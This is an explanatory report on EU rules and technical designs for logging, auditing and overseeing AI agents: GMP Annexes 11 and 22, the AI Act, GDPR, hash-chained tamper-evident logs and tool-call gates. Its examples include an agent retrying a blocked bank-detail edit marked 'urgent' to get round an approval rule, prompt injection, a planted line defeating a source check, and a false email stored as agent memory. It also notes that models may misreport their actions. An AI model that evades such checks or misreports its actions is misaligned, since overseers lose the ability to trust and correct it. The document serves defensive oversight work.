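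Supporters of the exclusion can argue that language models are hard to test. If a model may answer the same question differently next time, one successful test is weak evidence about later performance, and an investigator who reruns a disputed case may get a different result. The buyer of a language model also rarely knows what data it was trained on, and so cannot prove that the test questions were new to it. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) adds that a language model's explanations are rationales produced after the fact, and that its probabilities do not measure factual accuracy. The draft requires independent test data, an account of which features influenced a decision and, where applicable, confidence scores. Drapeau therefore expects that dropping the exclusion would matter little, since language models would struggle to meet the remaining requirements.

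A deterministic model can still be inaccurate, though, for example by consistently underrating every deviation at a packaging site. A company can measure the variation in a model's answers by running each test case many times and counting the failures. It can also fix a language model's version and choose settings under which the model nearly always repeats its answers. This removes much of the reason for the exclusion, but the draft would still exclude the model by name.

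Freezing the model does less to make an agent repeatable, because each tool call returns whatever the database or inbox contains at that moment, and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. The argument from testing is therefore stronger against an agent that chooses its own steps than against a language model that sorts reports into three categories, although the draft treats both alike.

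EMA put these disagreements to outside experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions, which include whether guardrails can reliably prevent or contain invented data, and what happens when a supplier controls the guardrails. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether controlling the risk could take so much effort that a company should not use such a model at all.

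Another question concerned faults that are hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient. An exclusion based on how easily errors can be detected could be narrower than one based on the type of model. It might allow a language model to draft a deviation report if an expert then compares every statement with the laboratory's records, because the expert could see a mistake. Exclusion would make more sense for decisions whose errors nobody would notice before the medicine reached patients. The drawback is that companies and inspectors would have to argue about detectability case by case, whereas an inspector can tell fairly quickly whether a system contains a language model.

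### Who changed what, when and why

Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which is now in force, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, whether a system needs an audit trail. The revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, calls for one in any system where users can create, change or delete manufacturing data, settings or access rights.

Each entry must identify the user who made the change, the old and new values, and the date and time. The system must record this as the event happens and ask the user for a reason whenever a value changes. No user may edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing may switch it off, and doing so must create an entry. An entry with these details would have supplied much of the evidence that an auditor needed about the misdirected €18,000.

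The draft also sets out how companies should review the audit trail. The reviewer must not have been directly involved in the work. Companies may concentrate on the riskiest changes instead of reading every entry, and a central part of the review is verifying the reason for each change examined. They should finish the review before releasing a batch of medicine unless they can justify detecting an unwarranted change later. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be to review changes to suppliers' bank details before each payment run.

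The draft is poorly suited to AI agents. It requires systems to log "all manual user interactions", which on a narrow reading would exclude edits that an agent makes through software. Changes that no person chose could then go unlogged. The draft also requires each user to have a personal account, but if an agent works through a clerk's login, the audit trail will attribute the agent's changes to the clerk. The reason recorded for a change is weaker evidence when an agent supplies it, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change.

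These gaps matter less if Annex 22 keeps agents out of critical work. If EMA decides to allow agents there, it will also need to revise Annex 11 so that the audit trail distinguishes an agent's actions from those of the person who instructed it. Paris reports that the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to work through and expected to finish over the summer of 2026.

The draft's provisions on outside suppliers are already useful for agents. A company that uses a vendor to run a system remains fully responsible for meeting the rules, and must be able to produce and explain the documentation from its own premises. Its contract should cover how the vendor releases new versions and whether the company can test them first. Companies deploying agents in any industry could ask their vendors for the same terms.

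### When a task becomes high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and applies across industries. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those for medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

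Most companies that deploy office agents need to check the second route. An agent with the same model and the same tools can move in or out of the high-risk category depending on its task:

| Task given to the agent | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Pay suppliers' invoices | Not high-risk |
| Rank job applicants | High-risk, as recruitment |
| Put CVs into a standard format for a recruiter | Exempt as a narrow procedural task, if the agent does not profile applicants |
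| Decide whether a private customer may buy on credit | High-risk, as an assessment of creditworthiness |
| Assign shifts according to employees' past behaviour | High-risk, as management of workers |

The exemption for CV formatting comes from a provision for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a person's assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. An agent that reformats CVs and adds a note on each candidate's likely commitment is probably profiling the candidates, so it would not be exempt.

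Risk under the Act differs from the risk that IMDA asks deployers to score. An agent that can send €18,000 to a fraudster is not high-risk under the Act, because the Act's list concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than a company's losses. Medicine manufacturing is not on the list either, so an AI system that inspects tablets could be critical under Annex 22 without being high-risk under the Act. A commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* describes a separate category, with lighter duties, for systems that interact with people, who might mistake them for humans. An agent that writes to suppliers or customers may fall into this category.

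The Act gives most of the design duties to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Under Article 25, a deployer can accidentally become a provider by changing a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. With traditional software, that might take months of development, but a manager could do it by telling a general office agent to rank job applicants. The medicine manufacturer using the agent would then be responsible for its logging, oversight and technical documentation, which the manufacturer may be unable to provide for someone else's product. A sensible precaution is to remove the agent's access to the recruitment system until somebody has approved this use.

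None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Other parts of the Act were not delayed. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

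Under Article 111, the high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule may be hard to apply to agents, because a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or interface.

### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. They should help identify situations in which the system might become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

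The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no equivalent list for an agent that ranks job applicants, so its provider might record the time and the final ranking and argue that this is enough. An auditor who wanted to know why a candidate came last would also need the selection criteria, the documents the agent read, the version of the model, and any changes a recruiter made.

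The draft of Annex 11 is much more specific about changes to data, but complying with it would not give the auditor an answer either, because an agent can read 400 CVs and rank them without changing any existing data. A deployer that wants to reconstruct an agent's decisions will therefore have to record more than either rulebook lists.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The people in charge must be able to:

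- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

The article requires that people have these abilities, but not that they approve each action. A recruiter could comply by supervising the agent's rankings as a whole, if they understood the rankings well enough to intervene. Only remote biometric identification has a stricter general rule, under which two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A stop button can't undo a rejection email that the agent has already sent, just as it can't undo a payment.

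Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Relying on an overworked clerk who approves every request would be hard to reconcile with the oversight duty, even if the log shows a human approval for each step. In an investigation, evidence of the overseers' competence and workload might therefore matter as much as the approvals.

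Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor holds the logs, the deployer could technically comply with Article 26 but have no logs to show an auditor. The deployer can avoid this by securing access to the logs in its contract with the vendor, as the draft of Annex 11 would in effect require a medicine maker to do.

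Keeping records for six months would have been long enough for the supplier who telephoned after three weeks. It is short for an annual audit, because a company that deleted records after six months would have lost half the year's. The existing GMP rules on documentation are far stricter, requiring manufacturers to keep a batch's records for at least five years after its certification or one year after its expiry, whichever is later.

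### What the logging standards add

Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European draft standard for logging, EN 18229-1, is meant to have this status. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for further help with implementation.

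ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities and requirements for logging, and an information model, which is a shared structure for describing events. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the standard is designed for use with a risk management system. A company therefore has to work out which events matter for the risks of its own system. The shared structure should make it easier to combine logs from different products, which matters when an agent from one supplier uses tools from several others.

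EN 18229-1 connects that work to the Act. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft covers how to use risk management to select events, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions for use must contain. It distinguishes changes inside a system, such as changes in its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as changes in its users or environment. For the recruitment agent, a sudden shift in the scores it gives would be an internal change, and its first use by a foreign subsidiary would be an external one. A log that recorded both kinds of change might have exposed the problem at the packaging site much sooner.

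Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and EN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. Both cover AI systems in general, so a deployer may still have to decide how to represent an agent's tool calls, blocked attempts and delegation chain. A company buying an agent now can use the drafts to question a vendor about its logs, but it can't yet rely on the drafts as proof of compliance.

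### Personal data in the logs

If the manufacturer's recruitment agent ranks 400 applicants, a full log will contain their CVs and messages, the agent's comments on each applicant, and the names of the recruiters who reviewed the results. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). It also requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, which is hard to do without records.

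The AI Act resolves part of the conflict by letting data protection law override the six-month minimum, but it doesn't specify when that happens. It also doesn't specify what logs must contain, so a company that records every prompt and document cannot cite a provision requiring this and must justify each type of data by its own need for traceability. Recording very little avoids that problem but may leave the company unable to explain a decision.

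The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but because of the postponement, the Act's duty to keep logs won't apply to recruitment until December 2027. Until then, a company that logs a recruitment agent's work will usually need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in detecting errors and discrimination, and must weigh that interest against the applicants' rights. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends a legal basis for certain processing to detect bias. This does not give companies a general permission to keep complete logs.

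In 2021, well before companies began to use agents, the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping logs of access to personal data for six months to a year in ordinary cases, and longer if the organisation can show a particular need. The Act's minimum is also six months. But CNIL's advice covered records of who opened or changed a file, which contain far less personal information than an agent's full working history.

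One log entry can concern several people, as a Finnish case shows. A bank customer who had also worked for the bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Finnish authority refused to order disclosure because, in its view, the log data concerned the employees rather than the customer. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Pankki S* that a customer is entitled to know when and why somebody consulted the data, though not normally which employees did so, unless their names are essential for exercising the customer's rights. A deployer can expect similar requests about agents, which will be easier to answer if its log records the purpose of each access separately from the identity of the employee behind it.

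The manufacturer could reduce the conflict by keeping a short record for longer than the full one. It could log a reference to each CV, the selection criteria, the score and the recruiter's decision, and leave the CV itself in the recruitment system with its own deletion date. Once the CV is deleted, however, an auditor can see that the agent ranked one applicant below another but can't judge whether the ranking was right. The manufacturer could therefore keep the full material until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to establish or defend legal claims, but this doesn't justify keeping everything indefinitely in case somebody sues.

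Recruiters and clerks also have rights over the records of their work. A log that shows who approved each of an agent's requests, and how quickly, can reveal careless supervision, and the draft of Annex 22 would require medicine makers to monitor operators' consistency in some cases. An employer could easily use the same log to measure productivity, but CNIL's security guidance treats using system logs to count working hours as an unlawful change of purpose. If the manufacturer had an AI system rate its clerks from their approval records, that system would be high-risk under the AI Act's rules on employment.

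## What an audit trail must record, and how it is protected from alteration

The AI Act requires some agents to keep logs but does not specify most of their contents, so deployers largely have to decide what to record. Nian and colleagues start from the conclusion an auditor would need to reach, which depends on the answers to five questions.

### Five questions and their measures

| Auditor's question | Condition | Measure |
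|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record (coverage), and the average share of necessary details that survive for each recorded action (fidelity) |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows, and the time or number of steps in the missing phases |
| Was the rule kept? | Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
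| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to the person behind them |
| Can the record be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3 |

Each of the first two conditions has two measures because a log can leave out whole events or only some of their details. If a payment run includes 20 relevant actions and the log shows 18 of them, its coverage is 90 per cent. If each entry records four of the eight details needed to reconstruct the action, the log's fidelity is 50 per cent. Similarly, a log that shows nine of a run's ten phases may have missed one step or many.

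Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if its record reaches a chosen threshold on every measure in the table. Three other measures describe the quality of an audit but do not affect whether the run counts as auditable: how soon after a breach the record is sufficient to establish that it occurred, how much of the responsibility chain survives on average, and how long the record takes to verify.

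The deployer has to choose the thresholds, and the paper offers no guidance on suitable values. A percentage can mislead, because every action counts equally. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the log omits only the change of bank details, coverage is still 99.9 per cent. The manufacturer would do better to require complete coverage of payments and register changes and accept less for routine searches. It can't calculate coverage from the log alone, because the log doesn't show which actions are missing. It has to compare the log with a test run in which it knows every action, or with an independent record such as the bank's statement.

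### A record of one change of bank details

Suppose that, after the misdirected payment of €18,000, the manufacturer lets the agent edit bank details again under a new rule. An employee other than the one who started the run must first call the supplier on the number already on file and then approve the change. Until that happens, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls blocks the edit. When another supplier reports a new account, the record of the change might look like this:

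| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 10.42.07, by the server's clock | Whether the approval came before the change |
| Agent and capacity | Accounts-payable agent, acting for a clerk and not on its own schedule | Whether the agent or a person made the edit, and on whose behalf |
| Instructing person | Clerk A, who asked it to pay the week's invoices | Who started the run |
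| Delegation chain | Clerk A → accounts-payable agent → register tool | Whether another agent passed on the task |
| Permission used | Write access to the supplier register, which the finance director granted until 6 p.m. | Whether the agent was entitled to make the edit |
| Inputs seen | The supplier's email, the invoice, the purchase order and the existing register entry | What prompted the change |
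| Full arguments | Supplier 0417; old account ending 3391; new account ending 8820 | What the agent asked the tool to change |
| Result | Entry updated, no error | Whether the change took effect |
| Rule checked | Bank-details rule, version 3: approval required | Which rule applied that day |
| Blocked attempts and retries | 10.29, edit without approval; 10.30, same edit marked "urgent" | Whether the agent tried to get round the rule |
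| Approval | Clerk B, 10.41, who reported calling the number on file; text of the request | Whether the right person approved this particular change |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tools | Whether the agent had changed since its last test |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) specifies much the same information in eight groups: the agent's intended action, the policy check, the human approval, the action carried out, its effects, and the origins of the context, the code and the delegated task. Recording the intended action separately from the one carried out matters if software alters a call before running it. If the agent asked to change supplier 0417 and the tool changed supplier 0471, the fault lies in the software between the agent and the tool.

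The Flight Recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, because anyone able to write to the log could enter "approved by Clerk B" in a text field.

The entries on identity and permission follow advice from IMDA. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the deployer should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If Clerk A had no right to edit the register, an auditor could see from the permission entry that the agent's access came from the finance director.

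Separate fields also make the record easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that the system had run on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the relevant field returned only the correct entry. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so an investigator with an unfamiliar problem should expect a smaller advantage.

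### How one missing field defeats a rule

Without the approver's name, the record would still show that somebody approved the change at 10.41, about a minute before the agent made it. But the rule requires a second employee to approve it, and the auditor couldn't tell whether Clerk B did so or Clerk A approved an edit in their own run.

Nian and colleagues allow for this by giving each rule three possible results: kept, broken or undecidable. A rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from all the entries that bear on it, however many there are. For example, if a log never stores approvers' names, an auditor cannot decide the second-employee rule for any change the manufacturer makes.

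The result follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be required. An auditor could sometimes be less strict. If a reliable log showed no approval at all, the change would have broken the rule, and the missing name would not matter. The result still gives the manufacturer a reason, when designing the log, to write down its rules first and then check that the log has every field they need, since a field added after an incident helps only with later changes.

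This works for structural rules, which software can check by comparing recorded fields. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer depends on what a message means, so people may disagree about whether an agent broke it even when the record is complete.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors

A complete record is of little use to the supplier if the manufacturer could have rewritten it before the dispute. A record is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it. Tamper-evident records usually rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit of an account number produces a completely different hash, and with a sound function, finding other data with the same hash is impractical.

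1. **Fix the format.** The recorder writes each entry in a standard form, so that the same data always produces the same bytes and therefore the same hash.
2. **Link the entries.** It adds the previous entry's hash to the new entry and then hashes the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, uses the word "GENESIS" instead.
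3. **Sign.** The recorder signs entries or batches with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. **Anchor outside.** At intervals, the recorder condenses a batch of entries into a single hash and deposits it somewhere that the company doesn't control.

To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes in order. If somebody has altered the account number in entry 57, that entry's new hash will not match the one stored in entry 58. But a person who controls the server can also recompute the hashes of entry 58 and every later entry, so the forged chain passes the check. A signature prevents this only if the forger doesn't have the key. The manufacturer holds its own key, so its supplier would still have to trust the manufacturer.

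Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

| Level | Protection | What someone might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing reveals a change | Edit or delete any entry |
| 1. Append-only | The storage prevents deletion and reordering | Alter the contents of an entry |
| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry contains the hash of the one before | Alter an entry and recompute all later hashes |
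| 3. Signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures | Alter entries and sign them again, if they hold the key |

The scale has no separate level for outside anchoring, although this is what protects the supplier from a dishonest manufacturer. The Flight Recorder does it in batches of 100 entries. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs and continues until a single hash remains, the root of what computer scientists call a Merkle tree. It then combines this root with the result for the previous batch:

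*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ∥ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining the two values before hashing them. The company publishes only *R*ₜ, from which nobody can read the entries. To prove later that the change of bank details was in the batch, the company shows the auditor that entry, about seven hashes from the tree and the preceding *R*ₜ₋₁. The other 99 entries can stay private. Because each *R*ₜ depends on the one before, the auditor can also detect a missing batch.

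Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding batches caught those changes too. Neither layer detected a fork, in which someone produces a second, internally consistent history from the same starting point. Comparing the forged history with the outside anchors revealed the fork in all ten trials.

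The anchor could be a public blockchain, but there are simpler choices. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Companies that already agree on an auditor may find it cheaper to use a timestamping service or a public log that others can monitor. A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on whom to trust. A manufacturer with a few payment runs a week could also send the latest hash to its outside accountants each evening.

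An intruder could rewrite entries until the next anchor. At one action a second, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Using measured transaction sizes and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of this size costs $2.30 on a low-cost network that settles on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would shorten the exposure to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23. Recording an entry takes about 48 microseconds, and each entry occupies 512 bytes.

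Signing or anchoring a log cannot show whether someone changed it earlier. If the manufacturer signs its log on the day the supplier complains, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since that day.

### Three designs compared

The hash chain in the software by Ojewale and colleagues instead protects the history of a language model, from the choice of training data through testing and deployment to incidents. The trail records human decisions as separate events, including approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (formal statements, for example that testing is complete), each with an owner, a reason and a scope. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators use the trail to find out which version was live, what settings it had and who approved it.

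Nian and colleagues object that this history covers the model's lifecycle but not the agent's actions, such as tool calls, retries and hand-offs. The manufacturer needs both, because a record of actions shows that the agent edited the register at 10.42, while a record of decisions shows who gave it the editing tool and whether anyone had tested it first. If both records use the same identifier for the deployed agent, an auditor can link them.

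IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, controls and records the actions of its payroll agent, which calculates and pays salaries and expenses. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent by issuing a digital credential that names the employee records it may use and limits expenses and the total transfer. Every action passes through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software should be unable to read or alter. This environment blocks any action the credential doesn't allow, and a ledger records every step, including blocked ones.

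| | Model audit trail | Agent Flight Recorder | Terminal 3's payroll ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Changes to a model and decisions about it | Each action by an agent | Each step of a payroll run |
| How it records authority | Approvals, waivers and attestations | Approval and delegated authority for each action | A credential for one monthly cycle |
| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures | Hash chain, batches and outside anchors | Hardware-backed cryptographic ledger |
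| Evidence that it works | An open-source prototype | Tests on simulated runs and five real coding runs | A company case study without test results |

The monthly credential is the most useful idea to copy for the accounts-payable agent, because the finance director sets a payment ceiling before each run and the auditor can check the payments against it. The model audit trail has the weakest protection of the three unless the deployer adds signatures or anchors. A plain hash chain remains valid after someone removes its last entries, so replaying it does not reveal that the log has been cut short, although Ojewale and colleagues expect it to.

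A company and the vendor that supplies its model may not want to show each other their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each publish signed references to particular log entries, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model's version. The company could then check which version the vendor was running on a given date without seeing the vendor's training data.

The designs also handle confidential content differently. Terminal 3's agent sees reference numbers in place of salaries and bank accounts, so it can't leak that data. The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each entry with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The company can also make personal data unreadable by destroying the keys, including the one for the whole batch, without breaking the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies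 the GDPR's erasure rules; compliance may depend on what the remaining details reveal.

### An intact record may be incomplete or false

These measures protect entries only after the recorder has written them. If a developer gives the accounts-payable agent a general database tool, and the agent uses it to change an account number without going through the register tool, the hash chain will still verify but contain no trace of the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude completeness from their system's goals. They suggest that protected hardware could later help by proving that the software that relays tool calls is an unmodified, published version.

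The manufacturer can catch some omissions by comparing independent records, as accountants do. Every payment on the bank's statement and every new account number in the register's own history should have an entry in the agent's log. The comparison covers the actions that move money, but it won't reveal what the agent read or which attempts failed.

A missing entry can also be ambiguous. If the log contains no approval, nobody may have given one, or the recorder may have failed to store it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart. A log that shows an approval phase opening and closing without a decision is much better evidence that nobody gave approval than a log with no record of the phase.

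A complete record may still contain a false statement. Clerk B may have ticked the box for calling the supplier without making the call. The signature proves that Clerk B made the statement and the hash chain proves that nobody has changed it, but neither proves that the call took place. To check this, the manufacturer could link the approval to its phone system's call log.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that the harness, the software that runs the model, should write the audit record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Even then, the harness must not rely on a document's own text to establish where it came from. In one experiment they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to link each result to the tool call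 that produced it.

The order of entries also does not establish cause. If a suspicious email arrives at 10.28 and the agent tries to change an account at 10.29, the email is an obvious possible cause, but the agent might have been acting on an instruction from the day before. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail shows only the order of events, and that an investigator has to work out what caused them.

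### How ready are existing agents?

To estimate how far current agents fall short, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan reported 617 security weaknesses in the code and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

These are counts of possible security weaknesses, and they don't show how many of the projects could support an audit. A log can accurately record a harmful command that the tool should have refused, so Nian and colleagues go too far when they argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. The raw count may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the same scanner examined OpenClaw, it automatically marked 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected the way OpenClaw is meant to trust its extensions.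 The earlier scan still suggests that the projects' developers had paid too little attention to security.

Aegis, developed by some of the same researchers, is a gate between an agent and its tools. It checks the arguments of each call for signs of danger, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the call and the decision in a signed hash chain, which puts it at level 3.

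Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, an accounts-payable run of 125 calls would produce one or two false alarms. A clerk could manage these, but they would be tiresome in a company with thousands of runs.

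The researchers chose the 48 attacks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the gate would stop an attacker who has studied it. A fraudulent change of bank details might contain no sign of danger, since the new account number looks like any other. Aegis would need a specific rule to hold such changes for approval. Aegis also records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it, so the manufacturer would itself have to add that chain to the record.

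Part of the record can sometimes be recovered after a log is lost. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which puts a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An investigator with the right keys can use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which part of a document. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test with all the agents' identifiers removed, attribution fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods.

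The method works only if the deployer sets up these patterns before the agents write anything. It can indicate who wrote a payment instruction, but it can't recover a missing approval or show whether a rule was followed. Its accuracy was below 25 per cent in the harder test, so investigators could treat the result as a lead but not as proof of responsibility.

### Long runs: memory, summaries and hand-offs

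Even a complete list of tool calls may not explain what an agent did over several days. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads an email on Monday that falsely says the finance director has approved all future changes to one supplier's account. The agent saves this as a note. On Thursday, in a new run, it reads the note and changes the account. Thursday's tool log shows the change, but the agent made it because of Monday's email and its own unrecorded decision to save the claim.

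Shah and Kathrotia call such movements of information "state transfers" and want the harness to record every one. They identify eight kinds, including reading from a tool, saving to memory, summarising earlier work and handing a task to another agent. A transfer can go wrong by letting in unchecked material, losing information as the software rewrites it, or only partly restoring an earlier state.

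**Memory.** The record of a saved note should include its source and how far the agent may rely on it. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, software that merged stored memories kept claims but dropped the limits on their use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted from the missing limits. In the example, the note would carry the label "claim in an outside email", and the harness could refuse to treat it as an approval.

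**Summaries.** A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces older parts of a long run with a summary. If Clerk A says at the start that one supplier is in dispute and must not be paid, the summary may leave this out. In one study, summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of users' constraints. The harness should therefore save the list of constraints before and after each summary, along with a link to the full text.

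When one agent passes work to another, the record should show the task, information and permissions passed on. This makes it possible to check that the second agent received no more authority than the first had.

If a run fails, the harness may roll back the files and conversation to an earlier point and try again. An approval from the failed attempt may then authorise a second payment unless the system counts how often the agent has used it. The model's server can also retain working data from the failed attempt. In one study, such data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. The record should identify both the saved state and the server session, though this may be impossible if the vendor doesn't reveal the session.

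Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them normal and half with a planted fault. Software that used the full records detected 98.3 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms. With a log of tool calls alone, it detected 16.7 per cent. With a log modelled on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, it detected 23.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of normal runs, mainly because the log lacked durable records of approvals.

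The new records were designed to expose the kinds of fault used in the test, so the gap would probably be narrower in real incidents. A further test showed how much the links between a piece of information and its source matter. With full records, the software identified the exact step where the fault began for 98.3 per cent of the faults, but without those links it did so for only 48.3 per cent. For Thursday's change of account, the missing link would be the one from the saved note to Monday's email.

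Audit records take up little space if they contain only identifiers, hashes and labels. The test records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. At 200 records a week, the accounts-payable agent would need less than six megabytes a year. A company with a million runs a day, each with a thousand transfers, would need about half a terabyte daily.

The material that the records refer to takes more space than the records themselves. An auditor can't read an email from its hash, so the company must keep the email for as long as any memory derived from it remains in use. Agents that operate a screen need the most storage, because the screen changes and can't be retrieved later unless it was captured at the time. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand transfers take hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. The company can reduce this by storing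 only the part of the screen that the agent used, but it may then lose a warning that appeared elsewhere.

### Logging advice and common formats

IMDA advises deployers to decide what they want logs for, such as stopping an agent in time, finding faults or connecting different systems, before choosing what to record. High-risk activities such as payments and database changes should come first. IMDA recommends monitoring the user's exchanges with the agent, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning separately, so that investigators can tell where a failure began. It also wants deployers to ensure that nobody can delete records of failed or problematic runs.

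This is a sensible starting point, but IMDA doesn't list the fields to record for a payment or a change of bank details, or say whether a hash chain is enough or a company needs outside anchors. It does identify a convenient place to record tool calls. Many agents reach company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and a deployer can log every request that passes through that connection. Tools that the agent reaches by another route would still need their own logs.

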